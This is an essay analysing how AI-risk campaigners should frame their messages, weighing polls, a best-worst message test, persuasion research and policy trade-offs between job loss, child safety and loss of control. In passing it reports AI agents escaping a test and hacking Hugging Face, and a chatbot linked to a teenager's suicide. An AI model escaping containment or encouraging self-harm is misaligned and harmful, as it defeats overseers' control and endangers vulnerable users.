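In June 2025, the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Only 31% felt confident that AI would benefit humanity. When asked about particular harms, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 52% worried that their children might befriend an AI and 69% that their children might start a romance with one.

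AI has moved up the public's list since then. In Public First's June poll in 15 countries, just over a third of people put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). In polling by Blue Rose Research, AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion (Gizmodo, *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*). But only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll, also from mid-2026, put AI in their top two issues. Low salience is still a problem for campaigners, but a smaller one than in 2025.

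Most surveys support the claim that near harms outrank loss of control, if "near harms" means misuse or job loss. The evidence is weaker for relationships. They were the largest worry in the foundation's survey, but relationships with AI came 15th of 16 concerns on Clearer Thinking's list, two places below superintelligence.

Campaigners also disagree about whether worry over loss of control was falling. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the foundation's survey, among others, as evidence that this worry was "holding steady" at around 60%. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post that supports their strategy, cites the foundation as evidence that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. A single survey can't show a trend, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll, and different wording could explain much of the drop. Neither figure safely supports the claim that warnings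 about extinction have backfired.

A campaigner who wants to lead with loss of control could cite AP-NORC's near tie between human control and workers' jobs as government priorities. People can call a goal important without giving up an evening for it, but that applies equally to both goals.

### Eighteen messages about AI

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the foundation tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States. The messages were similar in length, with three for each of six themes. The respondents came from five online panels, and the researchers weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

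The test used best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff. Each person picked the most and the least compelling message in 15 random sets of four. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

| Theme | Result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
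| Children | Also high, and the most consistent | Women; people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest people |
| Mental health | More often picked as least persuasive | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Inequality | More often picked as least persuasive | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth of six |

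The abstract describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", but the result for the youngest adults contradicts this. Existential risk came last or second to last in most other groups.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the order. The 1,063 respondents each saw 15 sets of four messages, or 15,945 sets in total, so each of the 18 messages appeared in about 3,543 sets. The main weakness is the small number of messages, with only three sentences representing everything a campaigner could say about extinction.

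One message can lower a whole theme's score. Of the three mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, the average was zero, which means people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. A single clumsy message could have lowered the existential risk theme's score in the same way.

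Trippenbach and colleagues varied the tactics within themes, using stories, appeals to consensus and plain statements of risk. Messages about jobs and children did better than those on other themes whatever the tactic. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only 18 messages and that better ones may exist.

Weapons of mass destruction was the only theme in the test close to misuse. No theme covered fraud, deepfakes, propaganda or surveillance, which are among the public's highest-ranked fears, so the test can't show whether a campaign would do better opening with scams than with jobs. The timing of the test may also have raised the weapons theme's score, since the researchers attribute some of it to worries about global security.

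### A ranking is not a measure of persuasion

Participants in the message test only compared sentences; none signed a petition or wrote to Congress. Best-worst scores are also relative, so one message would come first and another last whether all 18 worked well or none did.

A message can also seem compelling because the reader already agrees with it. In a group of 1,000 people who match Anthropic's survey, 640 worry about job loss and 270 about rogue AI. An advert about job loss could therefore persuade at most 360 more people to worry, compared with 730 for an advert about rogue AI.

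| | Job loss | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Already worried | 640 | 270 |
| Not yet worried | 360 | 730 |
| Newly worried, if the advert persuades one in ten | 36 | 73 |
| Worried afterwards | 676 | 343 |

The advert about rogue AI changes twice as many minds as the one about jobs, even though job loss still ranks first by a wide margin. To match that, the jobs advert would have to persuade about one in five of its remaining audience. It might well do so, but the ranking doesn't show whether it would.

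A campaign could try to get some of the 640 people who already worry about jobs to come to a meeting, instead of trying to make more people worry. This makes sense only if people act on the worries they rank high, and there is little evidence that they do.

In the foundation's own focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw their own employment as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that won the message test had a known weakness as a call to political action. A campaign could try to turn these private worries into collective demands, as unions do, but the test didn't examine whether any of its messages could do that.

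Changing opinions and changing behaviour may need different messages. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 people. The chatbots raised the share who signed real petitions by as much as 19.7 percentage points, but there was no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on actions. Giving people information helped to change their attitudes, with no sign that it helped to change their behaviour. A conversation with a chatbot differs from a leaflet, so the size of the effect won't carry over to an ordinary campaign. The result is still a reason not to choose a message by asking people which one sounds best.

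Some people do act on local concerns. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the largest AI safety protest with American town halls on data centres, some of which had to move outdoors to fit everyone. It treats the difference as evidence for focusing on concrete harms. But a planning meeting also has a date, a place and a decision that residents might change that night. Noise and electricity bills rarely appear on lists of AI dangers. The crowds suggest that people act when a problem is nearby and they have some power over it, even if it isn't their biggest worry.

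The foundation also looked for people who are easier to mobilise. It used 15 questions about opposing views of AI and the world to sort respondents into 20 groups, then picked five whose members had particular worries about AI and were more willing to take civic action. Because it chose these groups partly for that willingness, they aren't evidence that worry leads to action. They may still help a campaign decide whom to approach.

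One of the five groups, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", would number about 20 million adults across the five countries. They use AI heavily and fear for their own jobs. The "World Guardians", at about 31 million, feel their jobs are safer and worry more about society. In that group, 57% worried about AI decisions in warfare and 54% about AI decisions in politics. A campaign only about job losses would suit the Tech-Positive Urbanites better than the larger World Guardians group.

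### Death, doubling and personal relevance

Trippenbach and colleagues use four ideas from psychology to explain why messages about extinction might fail and messages about everyday concerns might work. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence for how these ideas apply to AI.

According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend their self-esteem and worldview, and may dismiss whatever reminded them. If so, a slogan such as "everyone dies" would lose people's attention as soon as it caught it. But the evidence for the theory is weaker than the paper suggests. When 21 laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments for the Many Labs 4 project, reminders of death didn't have the predicted effect.

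The theory also doesn't fit well with the paper's main example of a story that engaged people, the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. If people turned away from AI stories because the stories reminded them of death, they should have turned away from this one too.

The next barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an ability doubles every year. After ten years it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as great, but someone who expects the first year's gain to repeat each year would predict only 11 times. Experiments have found this bias even in highly educated people. It could easily make runaway AI progress feel unrealistic. But it should also make people underestimate how fast AI could take their jobs, so it doesn't explain why job loss did so much better than extinction.

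Personal relevance is a more promising explanation. A mother can picture her son talking to a chatbot all night more easily than she can picture a machine takeover. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they connect it to themselves (the self-reference effect). Trippenbach and colleagues extend this to political engagement, which seems plausible but needs separate evidence.

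*The As-If Machine* (2026) is about science funding, but it examines something closer to a campaigner's problem. Participants used an AI writing tool to imagine that cuts to training grants had left them waiting 14 months to see a specialist. Others read about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, or used the tool to write about an irrelevant topic, such as meeting a celebrity. According to the subtitle, personalised stories "make distant policy risks feel close". The researchers measured closeness separately from support for funding, and a campaigner should do the same. A patient who waits 14 months may blame the hospital and never think about training grants, and a worker who loses her job to software may blame her manager.

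The last idea is the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they recall an example. The paper illustrates it with Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little in May 2023, when researchers and company leaders signed a public statement on extinction, and stayed low afterwards. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after three deaths in the news. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the last of these, in August 2025.

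Searches are a rough measure, because people search for news out of curiosity, and the researchers warn that search patterns may not predict lasting activism. The heuristic could also come to favour loss of control as examples accumulate. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, helped to raise public concern because many viewers remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. By the same reasoning, a story about an AI agent escaping should be more persuasive now that one has escaped.

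Warnings about catastrophe can change people's views. Many newcomers in Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience raised their estimates of extinction risk after an hour of argument, and a single reading session on catastrophic risks shifted opinions in Hou and colleagues' experiment. In a pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*, some of the 100 participants read a three-minute article on superintelligence. Wilson, who ran the study to make the case for more outreach, reports that 52% of these readers said they had become at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risk, and 56% at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation. The readers may have overstated the change, because people often say what they think a researcher hopes to hear.

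None of this shows that messages about extinction persuade people as well as messages about jobs do. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments measured how people judged the risks, not what they would support or do. The claim that extinction messages persuade less may be right, but it rests mainly on the foundation's comparison of 18 sentences. A proper test would randomly assign people to see one of the messages or none, then count the signatures from each group.

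### Which worries lead to which laws

A campaign that fills town halls still has to win the right law. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about one AI harm to spill over to others, as worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually merged into one environmental agenda. They argue that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could then use those measures against catastrophic risks too.

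A campaign could win an age limit on chatbots and nothing else, and companies could fight back by calling the campaign a moral panic. Campaigners would have to keep pressing for change after their first victory.

Whether concern spills over depends on which remedy it suggests. Consider four policies that a campaign might win.

| Policy | Misuse | Job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deceptive deepfakes | Helps against some fraud and propaganda, if police can find the culprits | No effect | No effect |
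| Worker retraining | No effect | Helps people move to other work, if that work exists | No effect |
| Independent model testing | Can find out whether a model helps with weapons or hacking | Little effect | Can find some warning signs, if a bad result delays release |
| Pause in development | Stops new abilities from reaching criminals, who keep the old ones | Delays further losses but doesn't restore jobs | Gives researchers time, if all the leading developers stop |

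Job loss did best in the message test, but its most obvious remedies do nothing about loss of control. A laid-off translator who joins a campaign will probably ask for retraining, income support or limits on automation, and has no special reason to ask whether a new model resists being switched off. Deepfakes are among the harms people fear most, but banning them would not address loss of control either.

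Worry about harm to children leads more naturally to demands for testing, because parents could reasonably ask why nobody checked a chatbot before their children used it. The paper's example of spillover is about young people and chatbots, not jobs. Campaigners should consider what a worry leads people to demand as well as how many people have it.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter to someone whose only aim is a law that requires tests for loss of control.

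| Campaign opens with | Chance of winning a law | Chance that the law requires such tests | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Chatbots and children | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Loss of control | 8% | 90% | 7% |

The jobs campaign wins most often, but it achieves the least of what this campaigner wants. The direct campaign would overtake the one about children if its chance of winning a law rose from 8% to just over 11%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and much of the disagreement between campaigners is about them. A trade union would give the first column far more weight, because it wants protection for workers whether or not anyone tests a model.

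People may support rules to prevent an AI catastrophe even if they don't worry about one. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026, in which participants used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. The report's final list of policies includes government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch".

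Larger polls have found similar results. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that people chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative, including no regulation. The institute campaigns for such standards, but it paired most policies with the strongest objection to them, which makes the result more convincing than simple approval. Quinnipiac, which doesn't campaign for them, found 86% support for independent safety standards in September.

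This supports the idea that concern can carry over. But if most people already approve of testing, a campaign gains little by persuading them that it is a good idea. The campaign has to make them care enough to punish politicians who block testing.

### The case for naming extinction

Some campaigners think that leading with everyday harms is a mistake, partly for reasons unrelated to surveys. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who fear extinction should say so plainly, and that listeners take a warning more seriously when the speaker doesn't seem ashamed of it.

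The discussion at *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* lists the costs of talking about a "palatable" danger instead of the one the speaker most fears. Doing so uses up time, confuses people who are trying to understand the situation, and can alienate allies who share the larger fear but dislike the smaller proposal. Listeners may also sense that the speaker is hiding something. The example given is a person who fears superintelligence but talks to politicians only about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

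Soares uses SB 1047 to illustrate the problem. He says the California bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. Soares thinks politicians saw the bill as an attempt to control an ordinary industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. A friend of his who helped draft the bill concluded instead that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares accepts that the veto fits both explanations. One commenter objects that a stronger bill would have been even less likely to pass, since it would have lost supporters without winning over the companies that opposed it. Soares replies that he had expected a blunter bill to improve the debate even if it was less likely to pass.

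Soares's main evidence is the reception of his book. He and his co-author asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a striking response to a book with such a blunt title, but these readers had a professional interest in threats, and praising a book is a smaller commitment than voting for a law. Most elected officials declined to comment. Soares's experience suggests that a blunt warning won't end a conversation with influential people, but it is weak evidence of how the public would respond to a campaign leaflet.

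*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a 2026 account by a volunteer with about 160 hours of canvassing experience, is closer to that situation. The volunteer had recently worked around five shifts for Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary in New York. The volunteer told voters that people could "lose control over" AI and reports that about 90% of those who talked had the full conversation. The volunteer also judged which conversations were persuasive, and the results apply mainly to college-educated voters in one city.

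Those voters may not have understood "loss of control" as the canvasser did. A commenter points out that AI is already outside most people's control because companies, employers and governments decide how to use it, so a voter who agrees that loss of control is a concern may be thinking of her employer. The canvasser answers that political allies don't need the same reasons, as long as they want the same thing.

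The canvasser also worries about winning laws that do nothing about existential risk, such as bans on medical advice from chatbots. This is the strongest objection to relying on near harms. Legislators who pass such a ban can say they have dealt with AI, which may make the next bill harder to pass. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that a first law can also build the staff and expertise for a second. Both outcomes have happened in other fields, and the paper's comparison with the environment doesn't show which is more likely for AI.

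By late 2026, campaigners who wanted to speak directly could also point to majority support for slowing AI down, a milder form of a request that seemed extreme in 2023. In Labow's report on the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 77% of respondents chose either slowing down or stopping.

People can want a slower pace because they fear for their jobs, dislike data centres or distrust the companies, so their support for one doesn't show that warnings about extinction persuaded them. Supporting a slower pace is also different from supporting a full stop, which 30% chose in the Quinnipiac poll. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. A campaign would have to answer that argument whichever danger it opened with.

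A full stop to AI development could divide people who now agree. A commenter on the canvasser's post predicts that a stop would cause a recession, which would set people who fear for their jobs against those who fear extinction. A campaign that recruited mainly on jobs would then lose many members when it asked for a pause.

### Both kinds of danger in one message

Campaigners can raise more than one danger. Engagious recommends starting with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. Campaigners would then describe how OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, before turning to future catastrophes and the rules that might prevent them.

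The middle step seems to have mattered. The first script also moved from present harms to catastrophic risk, but it relied on the warnings from company heads that left conservatives unconvinced. So conservatives' concern about present harms didn't carry over to catastrophic risk by itself. When the second script described the break-in instead, Engagious found a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

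The two rounds weren't a controlled experiment. The second script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. Focus groups are also small, and participants influence one another. The finding is worth testing on a larger scale, especially since conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than the general idea of more regulation.

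Campaigners can also connect the dangers honestly. A chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to harm himself and an agent that breaks out of a test have both done something their developers didn't want. A campaigner can say that companies release systems they can't reliably control, cite the teenager's case as a current example, and explain why the same failure would be worse in a more capable system. This also answers Soares's complaint about candour, because the campaigner names the danger she fears most. He doesn't object to working with people on shared interests, as long as nobody hides their real reasons.

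Job loss has a much weaker connection to misalignment, because software that replaces workers is usually doing what its makers intended. A campaign can oppose both job loss and loss of control on the grounds that a few companies are making decisions for everyone else, but that argument is about power rather than misalignment.

### Present harms for their own sake

Some critics object to debating which harm makes the best opening for a campaign, because treating people's losses as a way into another subject implies that those losses matter less. If a recruitment program rejects women unfairly, they argue, the women deserve a remedy whether or not their case helps to pass a law on superintelligence. The same is true of the translator and the grandmother who sent bail money to a fraudster.

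AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises many AI optimists for a related habit of treating the arrival of human-level AI as a moment that will reopen every question of government. It quotes a suggestion that people could align a superintelligence and "then rely on it to solve our other problems". People who believe that have a reason to put off today's problems, as do people who think extinction makes those problems trivial by comparison.

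Hoes and Gilardi's evidence against distraction doesn't answer this objection, which is also about what campaigners do with their money and their political influence.

A coalition would be tested most when its members had to give something up. Suppose legislators offered independent testing of the most capable models if the coalition accepted a ban on state laws about AI in the workplace. A group that had talked about jobs only to get attention would be tempted to agree, and workers who had joined would have good reason to feel used.
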